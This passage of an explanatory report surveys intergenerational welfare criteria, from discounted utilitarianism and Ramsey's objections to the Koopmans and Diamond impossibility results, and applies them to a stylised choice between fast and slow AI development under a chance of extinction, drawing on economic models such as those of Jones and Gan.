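# Weighing Future Generations Without Discounted Utilitarianism: How Other Criteria Rank Fast, Risky AI Development

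## Generations, utility streams and the case against discounting

Intergenerational welfare economics studies how to compare policies that affect people living at different times. A carbon tax costs people alive now and mainly helps people not yet born. A nuclear waste store has to hold for thousands of years. Faster development of artificial intelligence may bring large gains early, with some chance that no later generation exists to share them. Ranking such policies requires a rule for weighing the welfare of different generations. The rule economists use most often gives a generation less weight the later it comes. Most philosophers reject that rule, as did the man who first worked out much of its mathematics.

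### Utility streams

A generation here is everyone living in one 30-year period. The present generation is number 0, the next is number 1, and the numbering has no fixed end. Each generation's welfare, or utility, is a single number from 0 to 1. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and a life at 1 is as good as any policy could make it. These utilities, listed in order, form a utility stream. For instance, the stream (0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, …) describes a modest, permanent improvement starting with generation 1.

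Representing each generation's welfare by a single number leaves out how unequally its members share that welfare, a simplification that the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, calls "by any standards far from innocuous". It also treats all generations as equal in size, and a scale that starts at 0 cannot represent lives worse than no life at all. The upper limit of 1 matters most when the future is uncertain, because without it, good enough prospects for one generation could justify almost any gamble with the rest.

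### Discounted utilitarianism

Classical utilitarians rank streams by adding up the utilities. Discounted utilitarians add them up too, but first multiply each one by a weight that shrinks at a steady pace:

W = u₀ + βu₁ + β²u₂ + β³u₃ + …

Here u₀ is the utility of generation 0, u₁ is the utility of generation 1, and so on. The discount factor β is the weight of one generation's utility relative to the previous generation's. When β = 1, every generation counts equally.

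Suppose two plans differ only in the utilities of generations 0, 1 and 2. Under the first plan, all three have utility 0.6. Under the second, generation 0 makes a sacrifice for its successors, and the utilities are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With a discount factor of β = 0.5, the first plan scores 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 1.05 and the second scores 0.4 + 0.35 + 0.225 = 0.975, so the first ranks higher. With β = 1, the totals are 1.8 and 2.0, so the sacrifice is worth making. The plans tie at β = 2/3.

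Economists usually quote a rate per year instead of a factor per generation. At an annual rate δ, β equals 1/(1 + δ)³⁰, so the tie at two-thirds corresponds to about 1.4% a year. Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over centuries. At 2% a year, the utility of generation 10, which lives 300 years from now, has a weight of 0.0026, so a benefit to that generation must be about 380 times as large as a benefit to generation 0 to count the same. At 0.1% a year, the weight is 0.74. Both rates come from studies of climate policy. Greaves lists 2% for the economist Martin Weitzman and 0.1% for Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's review of the subject.

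If the future never ends, each of these two weights is also the share of the sum's total weight that goes to generation 10 and everyone after it. All of history from about 2326 onward therefore has roughly 0.25% of the weight at 2%, compared with almost 75% at 0.1%.

### Reasons for giving later welfare less weight

People defend discounting for quite different reasons, and a single rate can easily mix them up.

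One reason to discount future consumption is that descendants may be richer. An extra £100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so if incomes grow, the same sum does less good later. Kenneth Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, thought this reason fairly uncontroversial. It enters the standard formula for the consumption discount rate, r = δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per head and η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With Arrow's tentative 1% for δ, 1.5 for η and growth of 2%, r is 4%, of which growth accounts for three percentage points. But a utility stream already includes this effect. If generation 5 is rich, u₅ is high and more money raises it only slightly, so discounting u₅ because generation 5 is rich would count the same fact twice.

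Our descendants may also never exist. If generation 5 has a 90% chance of existing, a benefit to it is worth less today, like any uncertain benefit, and even the strictest believer in equal treatment can accept this. Andreas Mogensen (2019) explains in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?* that Stern's 0.1% reflects only a yearly risk of human extinction, since Stern rejected any preference for earlier people as such, whereas William Nordhaus, another climate economist, chose 1.5%. The British government's formula, r = δ + L + μg, has a separate term for each reason to discount, with L for the risk of catastrophe and μ in place of η. According to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), the government set δ at 0.5%, the median answer in a survey of experts.

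The term δ represents pure time preference, which gives a person's welfare less weight merely because it comes later, even when wealth and the chance of existing are the same. The disagreement between discounted utilitarianism and its rivals is almost entirely about this term.

### Ramsey's objection

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. On the first page he refused to discount later enjoyments, which he called "ethically indefensible" and blamed on a weak imagination. He later worked through the discounted case and explained why the rate has to be constant. Suppose people in 1928 applied a high rate to the next fifty years and a lower one afterwards. They would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the low rate, but people in 2000 following the same rule would make that comparison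 at the high rate.

Ramsey offered little argument for his refusal to discount, but Greaves collects several from later writers. The basic one is impartiality. Curing a headache does a certain amount of good, and it is hard to see why that amount would depend on the date. Mogensen points out that even John Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, saw no grounds for pure time preference.

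Tyler Cowen gives a sharper argument. Suppose Sarah could live in this century with a welfare of 0.6 or in the next with a welfare of 0.7, and nobody else's welfare would change. The later life is better for Sarah and worse for no one. Yet a discounter would have to call it much worse, because at 2% a year, a welfare of 0.7 a century from now counts for about as much as 0.1 today.

Discounting also has trouble with the past. If the weights keep rising as one looks backward, deaths in the Middle Ages were worse than deaths today, which is absurd. If discounting applies only to the future, it leads to foreseeable regret. Greaves imagines a man called Ben who chooses on Monday to have one doughnut on Tuesday instead of two on Wednesday, knowing that by Wednesday he will value both days equally and wish he had waited. This is a problem for discounting, but not a decisive one. Ben never tries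 to undo his plan while he still can, and Greaves regards foreseeable regret as arguably less bad than foreseeable backtracking.

Ramsey had sounded different three years earlier, when he told a Cambridge discussion society that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". Arrow took this as Ramsey agreeing with discounting in a less moral mood. Partha Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, prefers an explanation he credits to the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, that Ramsey was giving his friends his private discount rate and the *Economic Journal* the public's rate.

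### Infinite sums

Without discounting, the sum of utilities over an endless future usually has no finite value. The total is infinite whether every generation gets 0.5 or every generation gets 0.6, so it does not show that everyone is better off in the second case. With a discount factor of β = 0.97 per generation, or about 0.1% a year, the totals are 16.7 and 20, so the second case ranks higher.

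Sometimes no best plan exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) describes David Gale's example of infinitely many generations sharing a cake that neither spoils nor grows. Extra cake benefits a generation less the more it already has, so a planner can improve any unequal division by making it more equal. But the only perfectly equal division gives every generation nothing, which is the worst possible plan.

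Ramsey anticipated this problem and avoided it by assuming that enjoyment has a ceiling, which he called Bliss. He proposed that a nation minimise its total shortfall from Bliss. If saving brings enjoyment up to the ceiling, or toward it fast enough, the total shortfall is finite even though total enjoyment is infinite. The method works only in such cases. In the two flat streams above, every generation falls short of 1, by 0.5 in one stream and by 0.4 in the other, so both total shortfalls are infinite.

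The difficulty is real, and Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed in the 1960s that it extends well beyond simple addition. But it is a weak defence of the discount rates that economists use. Greaves cites Dasgupta's observation that any positive rate, however tiny, would resolve the technical problem; a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year would leave generation 10 with practically its full weight. An infinite future may also be the wrong test, since humanity will presumably end at some point.

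### Excessive sacrifice

The more troubling reply is that equal weights would require people now to save a great deal, because investment grows and a pound saved today can give a great many later people more than a pound between them. Ramsey's rule for a nation that does not discount is that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the shortfall from Bliss. For a family with £500 a year and a Bliss level of 8 units of utility, he calculated that it should save about £300 and live on £200. Spending £200 yields 3 units, which is 5 short of Bliss. An extra pound at that level is worth a sixtieth of a unit, and 300 sixtieths make 5. Ramsey admitted that nobody would normally suggest saving nearly that much.

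Arrow reached a similar figure in a different way. In the simplest growth model, a society with no pure time preference should save a fraction 1/η of its income. The estimates of η available to him were 1.5 or less, so it should save at least two-thirds. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded that pure time preference must be positive.

This argument should be taken more seriously than the one from infinite sums, because it supports discount rates large enough to make a difference. But it depends heavily on η. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a more general formula for the best saving rate, (μ − δ)/(ημ), where μ is the return on capital. At a return of 5% a year, the values that Nordhaus used in 1994 (δ = 3%, η = 1) imply saving 40% of income, and Stern's (δ = 0.1%, η = 1) imply an outlandish 98%. William Cline,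 a third climate economist, did not discount utility at all, but his values imply only 67% because he set η at 1.5. At η = 4 the undiscounted answer would be 25%. Several economists have concluded that anyone who finds the sacrifices excessive should revise the utility function and keep the equal weights. Faster technical progress also reduces how much the present generation has to save.

Arrow's kind of worry also has a philosophical answer. The view that future welfare is as valuable as present welfare is a claim about which outcomes are better. It does not imply that the present generation must do whatever produces the best outcome, any more than a parent must feed strangers before feeding their own children. Cowen and Derek Parfit argued along these lines.

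Mogensen uses the same thought to defend discounting. People may care more about their children than their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than remote descendants, without thinking that anyone has a lower moral status. Giving later generations less weight could reflect these weakening ties. Parfit had objected that special ties do not excuse inflicting grave harms, and that they would in any case justify a discount rate that declines over time, not the standard constant one. Mogensen disputes both points. Even if he is right, a ranking based on partiality holds only for the generation that makes it. Generation 5, with its own children to think of, would rank the same streams differently.

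### What a welfare criterion has to do

A welfare criterion is a rule for ranking streams. Ideally it can rank any two streams, including ones that never end. Because a policy's outcome is uncertain, the criterion also has to rank gambles, such as a 95% chance of one stream and a 5% chance of another. If extinction is possible, some generations may never exist, so the criterion also needs a way to treat their places in the stream.

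Discounted utilitarianism easily accommodates risk and generations that may never exist. Analysts take the expected value of the discounted sum and enter 0 for any generation that never exists. This convenience probably explains much of the method's popularity, but it doesn't show that the method handles either issue well. In *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015) question its unique status on both counts. Some rival criteria compare running totals or long-run averages. Others weight each generation only by its chance of existing, focus on the worst-off generation, reserve some weight for the far future, give later generations extra protection when they are poorer, or assess how fairly the risks and their results fall on different generations.

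## Describing the choice between fast and slow AI development

Welfare criteria are easiest to compare when they rank the same pair of options. From here on, this report uses FAST and SLOW, a simplified version of the choice about how quickly to develop advanced AI. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic short, and they are not forecasts.

### The two options

Under SLOW, generation 0 holds back the most powerful AI until researchers have made it safe, and has a utility of 0.50. Generation 1 receives the first gains and has a utility of 0.60. Generation 2 and all later generations have 0.90. Under FAST, the same gains arrive one generation sooner, so generation 0 has 0.60 and any later generations have 0.90. However, under FAST there is a probability p, set at 0.10 in the base case, that AI wipes out humanity at the end of generation 0's period.

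| | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOW | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| FAST, humanity survives (probability 1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FAST, extinction (probability p) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are provisional, because economists and philosophers disagree about whether a generation that never exists should count as 0.

A risk of 10% is high but not outlandish. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

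SLOW, by contrast, carries no risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that much of the economic literature also assumes standing still is risk-free. They object that if any dangerous technology already exists, faster development can also lower the total risk, for instance by bringing protective technology sooner. The example is also unrealistic in that extinction under FAST comes only after generation 0 has lived out its period, so nobody alive today dies early. This separates present people's interest in survival from the claims of people not yet born.

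### Scoring an option that can turn out two ways

A criterion that ranks streams can't yet rank FAST, because FAST may lead to either of two streams. From here on, unless stated otherwise, we score each outcome as if it were certain and then average the scores, weighted by probability. In the base case, the score of FAST is nine-tenths of the score of the survival stream plus one-tenth of the score of the extinction stream. SLOW can lead to only one stream, so its score is the score of that stream.

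One could also average each generation's utility first, giving generation 1 an expected utility of 0.81 under FAST, and then score the stream of averages. The order of these two steps can reverse the ranking under criteria concerned with fairness, but it makes no difference under discounted utilitarianism, because the average of two sums equals the sum of the averages.

A criterion's tolerated risk is the value of p at which it stops ranking FAST above SLOW. If the tolerated risk is 5%, the criterion ranks FAST higher when the chance of extinction is 4% and SLOW higher when it is 6%.

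### The discounted utilitarian baseline

The discounted sum for SLOW is 0.5 + 0.6β + 0.9β²/(1 − β), where the last term adds up the 0.9s of generation 2 and all its successors. The sum for FAST is 0.6 + 0.9β/(1 − β) if humanity survives and 0.6 if it does not, so the expected score of FAST is

0.6 + (1 − p) × 0.9β/(1 − β).

Suppose for a moment that FAST were safe. It would then beat SLOW by 0.1 + 0.3β, since generation 0 is better off by 0.1, generation 1 by 0.3, and from generation 2 onward the two streams are identical. Against this gain stands a probability p of losing everything after generation 0, which is worth 0.9β/(1 − β). The options tie when p times that loss equals the gain:

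p* = (0.1 + 0.3β)(1 − β)/(0.9β)

The tolerated risk is the gain from going fast divided by the value of the future at stake. The figures below show this risk at the 2% and 0.1% rates from climate policy, Nordhaus's 1.5%, and the 0.5% in the British government's formula.

| Rate per year | β | Gain from going fast | Value of the future at stake | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.265 | 1.10 | 24.1% |
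| 1.5% | 0.64 | 0.292 | 1.60 | 18.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.86 | 0.358 | 5.53 | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.391 | 29.10 | 1.3% |

The gain barely changes from one row to the next, because it goes entirely to the two earliest generations, but the stake grows more than twentyfold. So two analysts can agree about everything AI will do, including the chance that it kills everyone, and still give opposite advice. At p = 0.10, an analyst who discounts at 2% a year scores FAST at 1.59 and SLOW at 1.44, while one who discounts at 0.1% scores FAST at 26.8 and SLOW at 29.3. The ranking flips at a discount rate of about 0.8% a year.

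At discount rates above roughly 6.9% a year, the tolerated risk passes 100%. Generation 0's extra 0.1 then outweighs the utility of all later generations, so FAST ranks higher even if extinction is certain. Nobody in the debate over pure time preference defends such a rate. But 7% is an ordinary return on an investment, and an analyst who carelessly discounted utilities at that rate would reach the same ranking.

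At the other extreme, as β approaches 1, the stake grows without limit and the tolerated risk falls toward zero. When β is close enough to 1, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would outweigh getting the gains a generation early.

### Growth against extinction

The best-known economic model of this choice has the same structure. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In the working-paper version, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, social welfare is the discounted sum of the utilities of everyone alive at each moment:

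U = ∫ e^(−ρt) N(t) u(c(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

N is the population, c is consumption per person, ρ is the discount rate and being dead has a utility of 0. If society does without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. If it adopts AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-off probability p that everyone dies immediately. (Jones calls this probability δ.) Adopting is better when (1 − p) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it, so the cut-off is

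p* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

This is again the gain from AI divided by the value of the future at stake.

The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. This is the curvature of utility, which Jones writes as γ instead of η. To set the scale, he assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, based on roughly $250,000 for the year of life and $40,000 for consumption.

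With γ = 2 and consumption measured so that today's level is 1, utility is 7 − 1/c. Utility today is therefore 6, and it cannot exceed 7 however much consumption grows. Jones's baseline discounts this flow at an effective 2% a year, a rate that combines time preference, births and a mortality rate of 1%. Divided by the initial population, which cancels in the comparison, welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. Since 325 is 95.1% of 341.7, the cut-off is 4.9%.

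With γ just above 1, which is close to logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds almost as much as the last, and the cut-off rises to 35%. Jones also considers a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and a case in which AI halves mortality.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
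| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth barely raises the cut-off when γ is 2 or 3, because it can only move people from 6 to the ceiling. In slides from August 2025, Jones gives the article's cut-off as 2% or less for both values of γ. This does not match the working paper's 4.9%, so it helps to name the version when quoting the result.

The running example allows far more risk than this, 24.1% against 4.9%, at about the same discount rate. Much of the difference comes from how much AI can improve lives. When Jones's utility scale for γ = 2 is rescaled to have a ceiling of 1 instead of 7, people today are at 0.86, whereas generation 0 under SLOW is at 0.50. The example is therefore generous to FAST if life in rich countries is already close to as good as wealth can make it.

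### When the discount rate matters

Jones's alternative to adopting AI is never adopting it, while SLOW only delays it. This difference matters greatly in his simplest model, where society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year of use, at an extinction risk of 1% a year. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption stays constant afterwards. The best plan is to stop when a year of life has become worth 10 times a year's consumption, 10 being the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With logarithmic utility that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity runs a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2 it takes four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio falls to 5, and society should not start at all because the value of life is already higher than that.

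The discount rate does not appear in that rule because the higher consumption and the loss from extinction both last for ever, so discounting shrinks them in the same proportion. The running example behaves in much the same way if SLOW is replaced by permanently doing without AI, with a utility of 0.50 for every generation. The tolerated risk is then 54% at β = 0.55 and 45% at β = 0.97, compared with 24.1% and 1.3% when the alternative is SLOW. High and low discounters therefore disagree about FAST and SLOW mostly because they disagree about how much delay matters.

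In Jones's fuller model, the discount rate matters again, even though the choice is still between AI now and no AI ever. With 2% growth and γ above 1, people without AI also approach the ceiling on utility, only more slowly, so ordinary growth is the equivalent of SLOW. As the effective discount rate falls to zero, so does the cut-off risk for a singularity, unless AI also reduces mortality.

If AI does reduce mortality, caring more about the future has the opposite effect. When Jones lowers ρ enough to bring the effective rate close to zero in the world with AI, the cut-offs for a singularity rise above 90%, even for γ = 3. His welfare sum counts everyone alive at each date, so longer lives mean more people and more total welfare. In another version, without discounting, he holds the number of births constant. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept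 up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

This way of treating future generations is contestable because it makes their number and length of life interchangeable with their chance of existing at all. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats the death of a tenth of the population in each period as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction. He also acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which could lower the cut-offs. The running example avoids this issue by keeping every generation the same size.

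### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones's 2025 paper takes the development of AI for granted and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A representative person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest. Extinction, if it comes, comes at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) βV,

where p(x) is the risk that remains after the spending, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life and β here discounts over ten years, not a generation. The baseline gives future generations no weight at all.

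Under the best plan, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three quantities: how responsive the risk is to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Jones offers cautious values for a rough calculation. If 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, the risk is 1%, and remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, then safety spending should equal 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8% of consumption.

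Jones's baseline is more optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. It assumes that half of the 1% risk is avoidable in principle, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. These inputs are guesses, so Jones also draws them at random from wide ranges, ten million times. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP across the draws. It is zero in a third of them, typically because the danger is slight or spending does little to reduce it.

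Jones includes later people by adding the welfare of one future generation, the same size as the present one. He values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American, which triples the value of survival. Spending in the baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the average over the random draws rises to 18.4%. But one generation is a very small part of an endless future. In the running example at β = 0.97, generation 1 accounts for only 3% of the value at stake.

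Jones stresses that even selfish people should spend a great deal on safety. In the running example, a selfish generation 0 would choose FAST whatever the risk, since it gets 0.60 whether or not catastrophe follows. The results differ because Jones's catastrophe kills the people who are deciding. But concern for one's own survival does not always favour caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) also counts only existing people, and supposes that a successful launch of superintelligence would extend their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching at once then beats never launching as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk p up to about 97%.

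When Bostrom allows for delay, discounting makes waiting more attractive, whereas in the running example it makes FAST more attractive. In his model, the benefit of launching is centuries of additional life, most of it far off, while the danger is immediate. In the running example, the gains from FAST come early and the losses are spread over all later time. If Bostrom also assumes that life after superintelligence would be much better and not just longer, discounting can favour an early launch again. A high discount rate therefore favours whichever option delivers its benefits sooner, which is not always the faster one.

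### Limiting the risk directly

Regulators could avoid valuing the future by setting a maximum risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a proposal that caps the chance of catastrophe in each month and allows no milestone in AI development to arrive more than 12 months late. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The deadline represents the lead over a rival, who might overtake if the delay were longer.

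Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as judgements, not estimates. At full speed, the final stretch of development lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The cap limits the combined hazard from three leading companies to about 4.9% a month. Without any safety research, the last and most capable model would be 57 times as hazardous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the companies devote all their computing power to it, so the work would take at least about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

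He also finds a policy that does keep them. Companies put all their computing power into safety research for a year, then develop AI on the original schedule, a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the development work that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth, and the rest goes into making the models safer. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. The policy gives up 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and customers get no AI services for the first two and a half.

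The cap alone does not guarantee a total risk as low as 8%. If the three companies stayed at their joint limit for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77.2%, slightly more than at full speed, because small monthly risks add up. An assessment of such a rule should therefore consider the cumulative risk as well as the monthly one.

Gan reports the loss of services and the risk of catastrophe without converting one into the other. His model has no later generations, and his measure of services stops after five years. The model is useful for finding out which limits are achievable, but not for judging whether cutting the risk from 75% to 8% is worth losing 13% of five years' services, or whether 8% is still far too high. If losing control meant extinction, 8% would be a third of the risk that the discounted utilitarian tolerates in the running example at a discount rate of 2% a year, and six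 times the risk tolerated at 0.1%. Setting the cap requires some view of what the lost future would have been worth.

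## What no criterion can deliver: the results of Koopmans and Diamond

Critics of discounting usually want a rule that treats all generations alike, responds to a gain for any of them and can compare any two futures. Economists found in the 1960s that these requirements conflict when the future has no end, and later work has shown the extent of the conflict. The theorems show what each criterion must give up, which often explains why it ranks a pair like FAST and SLOW strangely, but they don't identify the right criterion.

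### The requirements

A ranking satisfies Pareto, which economists call strong Pareto, if it places one stream above another whenever some generation gains and none loses. So it places (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, …) above (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …), even though only the first generation gains. Weak Pareto applies only when every generation gains, so it places (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, …) above (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …) but does not rank the previous pair.

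Finite anonymity, or just anonymity, means that swapping the utilities of two generations leaves a stream equally good. The streams (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, …) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, …) are therefore equally good, and so is any stream reached from them by finitely many swaps. Full anonymity also covers rearrangements that move infinitely many generations. It makes (1, 0, 1, 0, …) as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, …), although no finite number of swaps turns one into the other.

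Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. Suppose that giving everyone 0.49 is no better than some stream x, and that the same holds for 0.499, 0.4999, and so on. Then giving everyone 0.5, the limit of these streams, is no better than x either.

Stationarity means that adding the same generation to the front of two streams does not change their ranking. For example, if (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, …) is better than (0.5, 0.7, 0.5, …), then (0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, …) is better than (0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, …). *Choquet expected utility across time* (2019) points out that removing a shared first generation does not change the ranking either.

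A complete ranking compares every pair of streams, even if it ranks some as equal. One incomplete rule ranks a stream above another if its running total is higher from some generation onward. This rule cannot compare (0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), because the stream with the higher total changes with every generation.

Finally, a ranking has a numerical representation if some function gives each stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. The discounted sum is such a function. With β = 0.5, it gives 1.2 to a constant stream of 0.6 and 1 to a constant stream of 0.5. Any ranking with a numerical representation is complete, but some complete rankings don't have one.

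### Pareto against full anonymity

The simplest conflict needs only two levels of utility. It arises from a stream in which even-numbered generations have 1 and odd-numbered generations have 0, rearranged as follows.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utility | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Generation whose utility moves here | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 | … |
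| New utility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

Generation 1 receives generation 2's 1, generation 2 receives generation 4's, and so on up the even numbers. The zeros move the other way, from generation 1 to 3, from 3 to 5, and so on. Every original utility appears exactly once in the new stream, so full anonymity makes the two streams equally good. But generation 1 has gained and nobody has lost, so by Pareto the new stream is better. No ranking can therefore satisfy both full anonymity and Pareto.

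This could not happen with finitely many generations, since one of them would still have the 0. Finite anonymity avoids the contradiction in the same way, because a finite number of swaps cannot create an extra 1.

Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, prefer another way of weakening full anonymity. Their requirement is that if one stream is at least as good as another, it remains so after the same rearrangement of both, however many generations move. It is compatible with Pareto, but not with completeness, as they show by an argument they credit to the philosopher Amanda Askell. Consider three streams:

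X = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
Y = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)
Z = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

One rearrangement swaps X and Y. If either were better, applying that rearrangement to both would make the other better, so X and Y must tie in a complete ranking. Another rearrangement swaps Y and Z, so they must tie too. X would then tie with Z, although the only difference between them is that generation 0 has 1 in X and 0 in Z.

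### Koopmans and the source of impatience

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) assumed that a ranking of endless consumption programmes is continuous and stationary, and that a best and a worst programme exist. He also assumed sensitivity, meaning that a change in the first period alone can matter, and separability, meaning that the ranking of what happens in one period does not depend on what happens in the others. He assumed neither equal treatment nor a preference for earlier benefits, yet he showed that his postulates together imply such a preference, "at least for certain broad classes of programs". HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a teaching page, presents positive time preference as a necessary consequence without that qualification.

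A special case shows how sensitivity and stationarity lead to impatience. Suppose the score is a weighted sum that runs from 0, when every generation has 0, to 1, when every generation has 1. Sensitivity means that raising generation 0 alone from 0 to 1 adds something to the score, say 0.3. That leaves a total weight of 0.7 for all later generations. Stationarity means that this weight is divided between generation 1 and its successors in the same proportions, so generation 1 gets 0.3 of the remaining 0.7, or 0.21. Generation 2 gets 0.3 of the remaining 0.49, or 0.147. Each weight is 0.7 times the one before, which is discounted utilitarianism with β = 0.7.

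Stationarity makes the weights shrink by the same factor from each generation to the next, because it repeats the same division at every step. Without it, the first ten generations could each have a weight of 0.05, leaving half the total for everyone after them. But the weights would still have to shrink eventually, since infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity, never 1.

HET Website defends the result on ethical grounds, arguing that without discounting, a planner might starve one generation to secure a tiny gain for all later ones. Suppose everyone has 0.5, and generation 0 drops to 0 so that each later generation can have 0.51. At β = 0.97 the permanent gain is worth 0.32, less than the loss of 0.5. With equal weights the gains add up without limit, so the sacrifice is worth making, even for a gain of 0.0001 per generation. This is a fair objection to adding up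 utilities equally over an endless future. But HET Website goes too far in concluding that if every generation counts equally, no single generation counts at all. Some rankings satisfy both anonymity and Pareto, and under those, a gain for any one generation always counts.

Koopmans also probably did not mean his theorem as advice to governments. *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) credits Diamond with the reminder that Koopmans's main concern in 1960 was an individual consumer. Stationarity is a reasonable description of a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow and would also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31, but that does not settle whether it should govern how one generation treats another. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* describes Koopmans as "quite uncomfortable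 with the result", based on his writing from 1964 and 1972.

### What stationarity costs and what dropping it costs

Stationarity can conflict with equal treatment even without a numerical score. In the streams X, Y and Z above, suppose that swapping each pair of neighbours makes no difference, generation 0 with 1, generation 2 with 3, and so on for ever. This assumption is far weaker than full anonymity, because no utility moves more than one place, but it implies that X and Y tie. Adding a generation with utility 0 to the front of each stream turns X into Y and Y into Z, so by stationarity Y and Z tie as well. Then X ties with Z, which contradicts Pareto.

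The abstract of *Intergenerational equity and stationarity* reports the same pattern more generally. Many ways of extending anonymity beyond finite swaps are compatible with Pareto, but stationarity severely limits them.

Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2021), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, trace the problem to the division described above. If a ranking is sensitive to the present, stationarity leaves less sensitivity for everything that follows. They use this to derive conflicts with equal treatment and with the requirement that the present should not dictate the ranking.

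A planner can give up stationarity, but Asheim and colleagues show that plans then become inconsistent over time if each generation applies the same non-stationary rule to its own future. Ramsey's example of a discount rate that falls after fifty years has this problem. The alternative is to tie the rule to calendar dates, so that later generations keep using the weights that the first one chose. A policy of holding back AI for several generations would face the same problem of inconsistency, since any generation in between could abandon it.

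### Diamond and continuity

Equal treatment conflicts with a well-behaved score even without stationarity. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, explored what several sets of axioms imply about impatience. According to Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, he introduced anonymity to formalize Ramsey's demand for equal treatment, and proved that no complete ranking can satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity together.

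A constructed stream of utilities shows the conflict. Generation 0 has utility 0. After it comes one generation with utility 1, then two with 1/2 and 1, then three with 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and so on, in ever longer blocks. In the block of 100 generations, utilities rise from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Suppose we rearrange the utilities so that generation 0 gets the 1 from the end of this block, the first generation in the block gets generation 0's utility of 0, and every other generation in the block gets the utility of the one before it. Generation 0 then gains 1, and each of the 100 generations loses 0.01.

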